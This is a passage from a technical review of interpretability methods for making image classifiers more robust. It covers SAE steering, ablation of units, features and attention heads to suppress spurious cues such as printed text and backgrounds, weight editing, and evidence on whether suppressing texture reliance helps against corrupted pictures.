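Steering did serious harm when the SAE rebuilt the vectors badly. The shared SAE lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on aircraft and 6.0 on scenes. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the problem with the fraction of variance unexplained:

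FVU = (squared distance between x and x̂) / (squared distance between x and the average vector)

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than always guessing the average. The shared SAE had an FVU of about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, where steering helped. Its FVU was 1.93 on the bird dataset CUB-200, even though its training data included that dataset, and steering lowered accuracy there by 3.0 points.

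The fallback computes the FVU of each image and leaves the image unsteered if the value exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires the usual range of FVU on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images, but no labels. The fallback prevented nearly all the harm on birds, aircraft and scenes, but also lost most of the gain on Caltech101. A low FVU didn't guarantee a benefit. With a stricter threshold, the fallback still steered 54% of the satellite images, and accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%.

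The Tiny-ImageNet results call for some caution. With a slightly looser threshold than the one in the table, the fallback left only 0.66% of images unsteered, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than without the fallback. The fallback alone could lower accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two runs probably differed in some other setting.

### Choosing the useful features

An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its most active features may describe the background or pose rather than the class. To estimate how much choosing better features could help, Chatzoudis and colleagues tested a variant that finds 50 similar training images for each input image and divides them into two groups by class. It then amplifies the features typical of one group and suppresses those typical of the other.

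With the true labels of the similar images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.1% to 81.95%. But the same procedure without an SAE, using the difference between the two groups' average CLIP vectors, reached 81.85%. The version without an SAE was clearly better on Tiny-ImageNet, at 80.4% against 73.3%, while the SAE version was better on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, at 58.8% against 56.4%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the labelled images, which would not be available for an unlabelled task. When CLIP's own guesses replaced the true labels, the SAE version was more accurate in four of six comparisons, most clearly on the birds. Separate features may therefore help most with fine distinctions between similar classes.

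### Features for colours and surfaces

Tigers had one of the large gains in this variant, with accuracy rising 36 points to 84%. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the original errors as confusion between stripes and a mane, but they did not identify a stripe feature or steer one on its own.

Stevens and colleagues edited single features that are closer to textures. They selected a blue jay's wing in an image and found a feature in a CLIP model that responds to blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. The change makes sense, but the feature may well represent colour rather than feather texture.

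Stevens and colleagues' second example used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, with an added layer that labels the contents of each patch. Suppressing a "sand" feature throughout one picture changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Unlike the edits to the fiddler crab pictures, this one didn't alter the photograph, so it is better evidence that the model uses the feature to recognise sand. But they show selected examples and don't report how often such edits succeed. The sand edit also changed the labels of patches rather than the category of a whole picture.

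Texture and colour are hard to separate because they usually occur in the same patches. To separate them, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raise or lower one SAE feature in the patches where it is most active, then use a separate decoder to generate an image from the edited activations. For example, two features might respond to the same patterned feathers, but editing one changes whether the pattern appears and editing the other changes its density.

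Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures help by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, where guessing would score 50%. For bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3, the language model scored 66.3% after seeing the photographs that activate the feature most, and 68.2% when it also saw the edited pictures. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation instead raised the score to 73.0%, and showing all three kinds raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet with the same vision model, adding the edited pictures to the other two kinds lowered the score slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The method is therefore most promising for telling apart features that differ in small details, such as the density of a pattern, though it improved the scores on bird photographs by less than two points.

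## Does suppressing units for a misleading cue make a classifier more robust?

Classifiers often make errors because they rely on a spurious cue, such as a word on an object or the water behind a bird. Suppressing the components that respond to the cue makes these errors less common. The improvement was only a few percentage points in some experiments and more than 20 in others. In CLIP, a large improvement came with worse results on pictures where the cue pointed to the right answer. Most of the experiments targeted printed text, hair colour or backgrounds.

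### Deleting text units

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the images. They trained a new ResNet18 on this dataset, so the network could learn to use the name as well as the object. To test it, they wrote a randomly chosen class name, usually a wrong one, on each of 1,000 new images. The network got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% without misleading names.

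They then used MILAN's descriptions to choose units to delete:

1. Describe 1,024 of the network's units and pick out those with "text", "word" or "letter" in the description. There were 300.
2. Ablate each of these on its own and record how much accuracy falls on validation images, which come from the training set but play no part in training.
3. Ablate the units one after another, starting with those whose removal did the least harm.

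Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, recovering 44% of the 11.1 points lost because of the names. The descriptions mattered, because when Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the units by the same test without using the descriptions, deleting them gained less than 1 point.

The 4.9-point gain is a best case, because Hernandez and colleagues chose to delete 13 units based on accuracy on the misleading test images. Someone repairing a real classifier may have no such images, so they also tried stopping at the last point before validation accuracy fell permanently. This rule allowed eight deletions and gained 3.1 points, or 31 of the 1,000 test images. They trained only one network, so repeating the experiment could easily give a somewhat different gain.

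The order of deletion may explain why so much of the damage remained. The validation images resemble the training images, so about half of them show the correct class name. A unit that helps the network use the name raises accuracy on these images, so the procedure deletes it late or never. On validation images without text, removing the same unit should do little harm, and the procedure would delete it much earlier. The roughly 290 text units still active may also have compensated for the deleted ones.

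### SAE features for hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues suppressed SAE features in CLIP, and they chose the features by measurement instead of by label. They divided the training images into those with the cue and those without it, then selected every feature in a layer for which

(average activation with the cue) > (average activation without the cue) + τ

and set the selected features to zero in every test image.

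The threshold τ matters because a spurious cue is correlated with the class. Suppose 90 of 100 training pictures with a water background show waterbirds, but only 10 of 100 with a land background do. A "water" feature that activates at 1 on water and 0 on land has a difference of 1 in mean activation between the two backgrounds. A "webbed feet" feature that activates at 1 on waterbirds and 0 on landbirds averages 0.9 on the water pictures and 0.1 on the land pictures, a difference of 0.8. The rule selects only the water feature when τ is 0.9, but at 0.5 it also selects the webbed feet feature, and the classifier loses real evidence about the bird. Comparing only pictures of waterbirds across the two backgrounds would avoid this mistake, because the feet are equally visible on both.

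Joseph and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 in each layer. In the strict setting, they chose the value that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. In the relaxed setting, they prioritised the worst group and allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table shows results, in per cent, for the layer that worked best for the worst group in each setting. In this version of CelebA, the classifier predicted the person's gender and blond hair was the spurious cue, the reverse of the task described earlier.

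| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.78 | 92.78 | 22.43 | 68.81 |
| SAE features, strict | 81.11 | 93.61 | 24.61 | 68.99 |
| SAE features, relaxed | 86.67 | 94.72 | 36.60 | 70.07 |
| Ordinary neurons, strict | 78.89 | 92.78 | 22.43 | 68.81 |
| Ordinary neurons, relaxed | 80.56 | 93.47 | 22.43 | 68.81 |

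Hair colour was the easier cue to suppress. In the strict setting, at least one SAE improved accuracy on CelebA's worst group in each of the 12 layers, while ablating random features never did. The gains are small in absolute terms, though. The published accuracies for this group differ by multiples of 0.56 points, which suggests the group had 180 photographs. If so, the strict setting corrected a net six photographs and the relaxed setting a net 16.

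On Waterbirds, the strict setting did not improve worst-group accuracy in seven of the 12 layers. Even the relaxed result of 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the background still misled CLIP about most birds in this group. The selection rule may be partly responsible. Joseph and colleagues describe the cue for this dataset as a water background, so the rule selects features that are more active on water. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as seems likely, those features were mostly inactive there anyway, and the land features that pointed to "landbird" were not suppressed.

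The SAE features did better than ordinary neurons on both datasets, but the comparison isn't quite even. On CelebA, each layer had up to five SAEs to choose from but only one set of neurons. Zero is also a normal value for an SAE feature but not for a neuron, so setting neurons to their mean instead of zero might have been a fairer test.

Suppressing a misleading cue may not require an SAE trained for the task. SAEs trained on ImageNet did about as well on CelebA as SAEs trained on CelebA, and they did better on Waterbirds than the one trained on Waterbirds. Hair features worked best in layers 7 to 9 and background features in layers 2 to 5, counting from 0. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a cue spread over the whole picture is easier to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other information. If so, textures might also be easier to separate there, but two cues are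 too few to establish a rule.

### Words written on the picture

If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger because the model was trained on images paired with captions. To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues took images from 100 ImageNet classes and added misleading words to a copy of each. Each pair differed only in the added text, so the selection rule could not pick up features for the objects by mistake. They then included every feature whose direction was similar to that of a selected one (a cosine above 0.2), for a total of 495 of the last layer's 49,152 features.

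They compared ablating these features with Defense-Prefix, a method Azuma and Matsui published in 2023. It trains an extra token that goes in front of each class name and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The table shows percentage accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
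| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features ablated | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The abstract claims state-of-the-art performance for the SAE method, but the method alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one of the three collections, by one point, and trails by one and four points on the others. The third collection is the only one where combining the two clearly beats using either alone. The results are still impressive for a method that trains nothing specifically to resist the attack, and the two defences are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the text side of CLIP and the SAE method changes the image side.

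Ablating the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. The drop could be larger in a task where text is good evidence, such as telling bottles apart by their labels.

### Removing attention heads from CLIP

The largest improvement on Waterbirds came from removing bigger components, called attention heads. Each self-attention block in a transformer has several heads that separately gather information from the other tokens, and the block adds their results together. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) showed in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that most of what goes directly into CLIP's final image vector comes from the heads in the last four attention blocks. Since the vector is a sum, they could remove one head's contribution without changing the others.

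To label an attention head, Gandelsman and colleagues recorded its output for many images and searched a large pool of descriptions written by a language model. Their program picked the description whose direction accounted for the most variation in the outputs, subtracted that part of the outputs, and repeated the search on what was left. The top descriptions often shared a theme. They named one head "locations" because its descriptions included park greenery, home interiors and subway stations, and another "textures" because its descriptions included woven baskets, houndstooth and quilted fabric.

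Removing the CLIP heads associated with the background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73%. A simple sum shows how this can correct some errors and cause others. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the animal heads add 0.3 to the margin of "waterbird" over "landbird" and the location heads subtract 0.5. The total is −0.2, so CLIP misclassifies the bird as a landbird. Without the location heads, the margin is 0.3 and the classification is correct. For a waterbird half hidden by waves, the animal heads might contribute −0.1 and the location heads +0.5, so removing the location heads would turn a correct classification into an error.

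A follow-up, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), shows this drawback by reporting the percentage accuracy for all four groups before and after ablating selected components in six models.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
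| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

CLIP's accuracy rose by over 20 points on each group with a misleading background and fell by about 10 on each of the others. If both kinds of bird are equally common, the ablation raises CLIP's overall accuracy only when more than about 30% of the pictures have a misleading background. If only 5% do, overall accuracy falls from about 91% to 83%. Swin gained 3 to 4 points on the misleading backgrounds with no measurable loss on the others, but it had made far fewer mistakes to begin with.

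A drop in ordinary accuracy can also be a sign that the repair is working. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes SpuFix, a correction for ImageNet classifiers that needs no retraining or additional labels. The paper measures how often a real picture of a class gets a higher score for that class than a picture with only the spurious cue, such as sand without a crab for "fiddler crab", and averages the result over the classes. In a ResNet-50, SpuFix raised this figure from 0.630 to 0.763 (chance is 0.5) and lowered test accuracy by 0.6%. Several of the new errors were on pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which the object wasn't visible, so the original network could only have got them right by using the surroundings.

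Labelling heads by hand takes time, and the descriptions don't always have a clear theme. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, therefore look for the relevant heads by comparing right and wrong answers. Using only pictures with a misleading background, they measure how much each head contributes to the choice between the two kinds of bird. A head that matters more in the wrong answers probably carries information about the background, and one that matters more in the right answers probably carries information about the bird. They mean-ablate each background head, though setting its output to zero worked equally well.

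They also amplify the heads that carry the bird. A language model lists visual differences between the classes, and CLIP's text network turns each difference into a direction u. The head's output z then becomes

z′ = z + (z · u / u · u) u

which doubles the part of z that lies along u. Someone has to check the list first, because the model may name the misleading cue. The example that Yeo and colleagues give for waterbirds and landbirds is in fact "water background" and "land background". The abstract reports a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other methods that need no training, for the combination of ablation and amplification.

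Yeo and colleagues left out CelebA because they found no significant gender bias in CLIP on that dataset. This seems to conflict with the 15-point gap that Joseph and colleagues started from. One possible reason is that most studies of gender bias on CelebA have the model predict hair colour, while Joseph and colleagues had it predict gender, and a model can be biased in one task but not the other.

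### Changing the weights for good

Changing a network's weights once avoids the extra code that ablation needs every time the network runs. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed the weights to replace the network's response to a cue with its response to something harmless. Their method starts from two versions of a picture, such as a teapot with a blank piece of paper on it and the same teapot with "iPod" written on the paper. It changes one layer so that the written word produces the same output as the blank paper.

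If W stands for the layer's weights, the new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the layer's input at the places where the word appears, and C describes the inputs that the layer normally receives. The method adjusts only Λ until the output matches the one for the blank paper. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small for other common inputs.

Suppose a unit's output is 1.0 × (iPod shape) + 0.8 × (the word "iPod"). A real iPod with a shape value of 4 and a teapot labeled "iPod" with a word value of 5 would both produce an output of 4.0. Ablating the unit would remove both responses, but the edit subtracts 0.8 from the second weight, which reduces the teapot's output to zero and leaves the real iPod's at 4.0.

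On a convolutional CLIP model, one edit of this kind corrected every error that the word "iPod" had caused in a test set of six photographs. It worked on the handwritten teapot example and on a picture of a can opener with typed text pasted onto it. But the test was very small and used only one word, whereas the 495 features that Joseph and colleagues ablated have to cover any word an attacker might choose.

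Santurkar and colleagues also edited VGG-16 so that it would treat a snowy road like a bare one. Snow is closer to a texture than the other cues, because they made the example by laying snow texture over the road in a picture of a police van. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. They also checked for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, where accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

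Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on new examples, did worse in both cases. It didn't help with the snowy roads. With the right settings, it corrected many errors on the iPod pictures, but it also lowered accuracy on real iPods or made the network associate the word with the object in the training example. In a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues altered things like roads and wheels in thousands of pictures, such as by making wheels wooden. Editing with three training examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped mainly with the class the examples came from and usually caused more errors in other classes than it corrected.

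This is good evidence against fine-tuning on a few images. It doesn't show that editing beats retraining on a large set of images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the class. If such a set exists, retraining can also teach the network to use better evidence, whereas ablation leaves it to rely on what it has already learned.

A later method uses SAE features to decide which weights to change. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the weights of the last layer by the rule

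w′ = w · max(0, 1 ± α|c|)

where c is the share of the feature's direction that falls on the unit feeding this weight, and α is the strength. A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign amplifies it. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. Changing the activations at run time had a similar effect, so the advantage of the permanent edit is convenience: the edited network needs no SAE and no extra computation.

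Flovik's main experiments suppress classes and shared features, such as towers, and don't measure robustness to a misleading cue. Suppressing the tower feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped, but hardly changed accuracy on churches, which have other recognisable parts. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which there was no reason to expect from the feature's label.

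The rule also does not depend on the sign of c, which could matter for spurious cues. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the striped shirt had the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the cupcake (0.8, −0.6). At α = 1, suppressing either one makes the same edit, multiplying the weights from neuron A by 0.2 and those from neuron B by 0.4. Subtracting the shirt's direction from the activations would instead leave most of the cupcake intact.

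### What someone has to know beforehand

All these repairs depend on information about the cue, and some need much more of it than others.

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Deleting text units, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | Words that describe the cue, and validation images with class labels |
| Suppressing SAE features, Joseph and colleagues | Training images sorted by the cue, and validation images sorted by class and cue |
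| Removing labelled heads, Gandelsman and colleagues | The name of the cue, and a person to read the descriptions of the heads |
| Comparing right and wrong answers, Yeo and colleagues | Images with labels for the class and the cue, though a model can guess the cue |
| Rewriting a layer, Santurkar and colleagues | One picture with and without the cue, and the place where the cue appears |
| Retraining | Many new pictures, or labels for the groups in the old ones, though some methods guess the groups |

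Printed text is the easiest cue to prepare for, since a program can add words to any picture, producing pairs that differ only in the text. For hair colour and backgrounds, people usually have to sort the pictures. Yeo and colleagues avoid some of this work by using CLIP to predict the background, but someone still has to specify which backgrounds to look for.

Most of these methods work only on cues that someone has already noticed. Santurkar and colleagues search for unnoticed cues with a program that finds a particular thing, such as grass, in many pictures, changes its appearance, and records which classes the network then gets wrong. When they changed the grass, VGG-16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same.

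## Would suppressing texture detectors make a classifier more robust?

Suppressing texture detectors might help with some kinds of damaged picture, but no published experiment appears to have ablated a group of them and then measured accuracy or robustness. One study ablated units with texture labels and recorded how the network's shape-based and texture-based answers changed, but it ablated only one unit at a time. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from retrained networks, altered pictures and units chosen in other ways. It suggests that reducing a classifier's reliance on texture doesn't reliably make it robust, and would lower its accuracy on classes defined by their texture.

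### The cat with elephant skin

People began to expect a benefit after an experiment with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. They showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, and computed

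shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These figures exclude answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

If a network recognises a cat mainly by its fur, then noise or bad weather that changes the look of the fur could mislead it even when the outline is still clear. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also handled almost every distortion they tested better than the ordinary network did, including noise and changes of contrast, but it did worse on blurred pictures.

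| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score for locating objects (Pascal VOC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures gave up texture and lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The small gain in accuracy came from a network trained on both kinds of picture, then on ordinary ones alone. Unlike this training, ablation can't teach a network better shape features.

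Geirhos and colleagues also counted more than patterns like stripes and fur as textures. For man-made objects, they often used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network could therefore give the texture answer "bottle" by using a bottle detector, and ablating its texture detectors might not change that answer.

### Ablating texture detectors one at a time

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They studied AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in a standard version and in a version with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network. They labelled the units with Network Dissection and then zeroed every unit, one at a time, while the network classified cue-conflict images. Each unit received two scores:

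- The shape score is the number of images for which the network originally gave the shape answer but changed it after the ablation.
- The texture score is the same count for images with an original texture answer.

Here are three of the units with texture labels:

| Network | Label | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet, layer 4 | Spiralled | 18 | 22 |
| Standard AlexNet, layer 5 | Cobwebbed | 3 | 17 |
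| Adversarially trained AlexNet, layer 5 | Banded | 17 | 19 |

The "cobwebbed" unit mostly helped AlexNet recognise animals by their fur. The "spiralled" unit responded to circular patterns, including clocks and car wheels, and without it AlexNet failed to recognise some clocks and cars that it had recognised by shape. On average, standard AlexNet's texture detectors had a texture score almost twice their shape score. In the adversarially trained version, the two scores were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that texture detectors also support shape-based recognition.

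The raw counts understate this for standard AlexNet. The network gave the texture answer on 74% of the images that counted and the shape answer on 26%, so 2.8 times as many texture answers could change. If ablating a texture detector changes twice as many texture answers as shape answers, then a shape answer is about 1.4 times as likely to change as a texture answer. In the adversarially trained version, where shape answers made up 65%, equal scores mean that a texture answer was almost twice as likely to change. Perhaps the rarer kind of answer usually wins by a small margin, so any disturbance can change it. Comparing texture detectors with other units from the same layer would help check this, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

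Their scores also don't show whether an ablation improves anything. When the classifier stops labeling the cat with elephant skin an "elephant", its new answer may be "cat" or something unrelated, and both count the same. Chen and colleagues give no figures for accuracy or robustness after ablation.

It is doubtful that a classifier with fewer texture detectors would rely less on texture. Adversarial training raised GoogLeNet's shape bias from 25% to 66%, but it also increased the number of units with texture labels by 34%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also had more texture detectors than the standard one. After further training on ordinary photographs, such a network lost texture detectors but went back to giving the texture answer 79.7% of the time. How later layers use the detectors seems to matter more than how many there are.

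### Choosing neurons by what they preserve

A different method of identifying texture neurons gives the opposite trend. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, repainted photographs with several textures and compared each neuron's outputs on pairs of pictures. A neuron counts towards texture if its outputs agree on different objects with the same texture, and towards shape if they agree on the same object with different textures. By this estimate, the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50 has 692 texture neurons and 349 shape neurons out of 2,048. Training on repainted pictures changes these numbers to 477 and 536. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, compared a wider range of models and also found that those with more shape neurons have fewer texture neurons.

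The two methods may identify different units. Network Dissection labels each unit with the best match from a fixed list that contains no shapes, so it may label a detector of curved outlines "spiralled". The method of Islam and colleagues measures both shape and texture, but a high correlation doesn't show which texture a neuron responds to, or whether it responds to colour.

Islam and colleagues also removed groups of these neurons. They had added a small network that uses the last stage's output to label each pixel with the object it belongs to, and they scored it by the average overlap between the labeled and true regions. The score fell from 50.9 to 37.6 without the 300 most texture-specific neurons, to 38.0 without the 300 most shape-specific neurons, and to 40.0 without 300 neurons linked to neither cue. The choice of neurons therefore made little difference to identifying the objects.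 It mattered more for the simpler task of separating objects from background, where the score fell from 70.6 to 66.3 without the texture neurons and to 61.6 without the shape neurons. This is some evidence that removing texture neurons can partly spare information about outlines. However, all these tests used ordinary photographs, so they don't measure robustness, and labeling pixels is a different task from classifying a picture.

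### Do classifiers depend on texture at all?

Suppressing texture detectors makes sense only if classifiers rely too much on texture, and researchers disagree about whether they do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that in cue-conflict images the new texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours the texture answer. They also suspect that the original experiment biased people towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline.

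Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

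| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

The loss is largest for local shape in every row, and ResNet-50's loss is much smaller with modern training. But by the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between the columns may reflect how much of each cue was removed. Shuffling small pieces also breaks up coarse patterns such as wide stripes.

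In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the claim that CNNs are biased toward texture, using much simpler pictures. Small networks learned to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, a task they could solve by shape or texture alone. Kayyam then swapped the textures, restricting them to the object, which avoided the problem with backgrounds. Accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

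Kayyam attributes the bias to the architecture of convolutional networks, whose filters cover small neighbourhoods. But texture alone also beat shape alone in a plain network without convolution and in a vision transformer, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide, and telling stripes from dots may just have been easier than telling a small square from a small circle.

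Tests that put cues in conflict and tests that remove a cue can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network gives "cat" 3 points for cat fur and 2 points for a cat's outline, and scores elephants in the same way. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat" and none for "elephant". A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network classifies it by texture and its shape bias is 0%. If someone smooths the fur away instead, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0, and accuracy doesn't change. Ablating the fur and skin detectors in this network would correct its answers on the conflict images without reducing its accuracy on ordinary ones. A real network would lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because the outline evidence is sometimes too weak to identify the object without texture.

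Some of the disagreement is about what counts as shape. Kayyam argues in the abstract of *Position* that evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments of an outline. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 needs local shape far more than overall shape. In both accounts, the network relies on small details, such as an ear or a patch of edges. This matters for ablation because detectors for ears and for fur may be in the same layer, and Cadena and colleagues found that units form a spectrum between the two types.

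### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the cue-conflict images themselves in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked people to identify the shape or the texture and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the original images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Convolutional networks often recognised neither cue. When choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average.

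Shape bias also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right. An ablation that destroys texture recognition without improving shape recognition would therefore raise the shape bias while making the classifier worse.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate pictures for shape and texture, from classes in which one of the two is distinctive, such as hourglasses for shape and brain coral for texture. Their score for each cue is its sensitivity, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class among all the network's answers. A first place counts as 1, a second as 0.5 and a hundredth as 0.01. They then define

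texture preference = (texture sensitivity) / (texture sensitivity + shape sensitivity)

ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new pictures, which is almost evenly balanced, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new pictures present one cue at a time, so the result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

The new test also casts doubt on the shape bias of adversarially trained networks. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that adversarial training strongly increased shape preference on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on their own test. Chen and colleagues do have other evidence that adversarial training changes a network's shape bias. They used photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had originally recognised. The adversarially trained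 version recognised 22% of them as black silhouettes, compared with 4% for the standard version. When pieces of each photograph were shuffled, it recognised 34%, compared with 58% for the standard version. These results cover only photographs that the adversarially trained network could still recognise, and the training had lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 58%.

### Does a shape bias protect against damaged pictures?

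Even if suppressing texture detectors did produce a shape bias, the classifier might not become more robust. Repainting the training pictures makes texture less useful, but it also gives the network more variety to learn from. To separate these effects, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes with different additional pictures (*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, 2021). Some versions were also trained on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program makes from photographs, with outlines but no texture.

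The table shows the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs.

| Additional training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
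| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and cut texture answers by more than half, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. The most robust network had only a moderate shape bias and was trained on plenty of natural texture. Every version trained on repainted pictures was more robust than the two that weren't. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles in the training pictures make a network robust, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with other networks.

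The results of Chen and colleagues also show no general benefit. On corrupted versions of photographs that both networks had originally recognised, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35% to 45%, but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58% to 39% and ResNet-50's from 57% to 49%. The effect also depended heavily on the type of corruption. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 11% to 56% with Gaussian noise and fell from 28% to 2% with fog. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training had made AlexNet's first filters smoother, so they blocked fine noise. This explains the gain on noisy pictures without reference to shape.

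### Changing the weight of existing features

The most encouraging evidence for steering comes from another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues. A normalisation layer ends by multiplying each channel by a gain and adding a constant. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only these gains and constants, leaving all the filters unchanged. They repeated this separately for each kind of corruption:

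| Corruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
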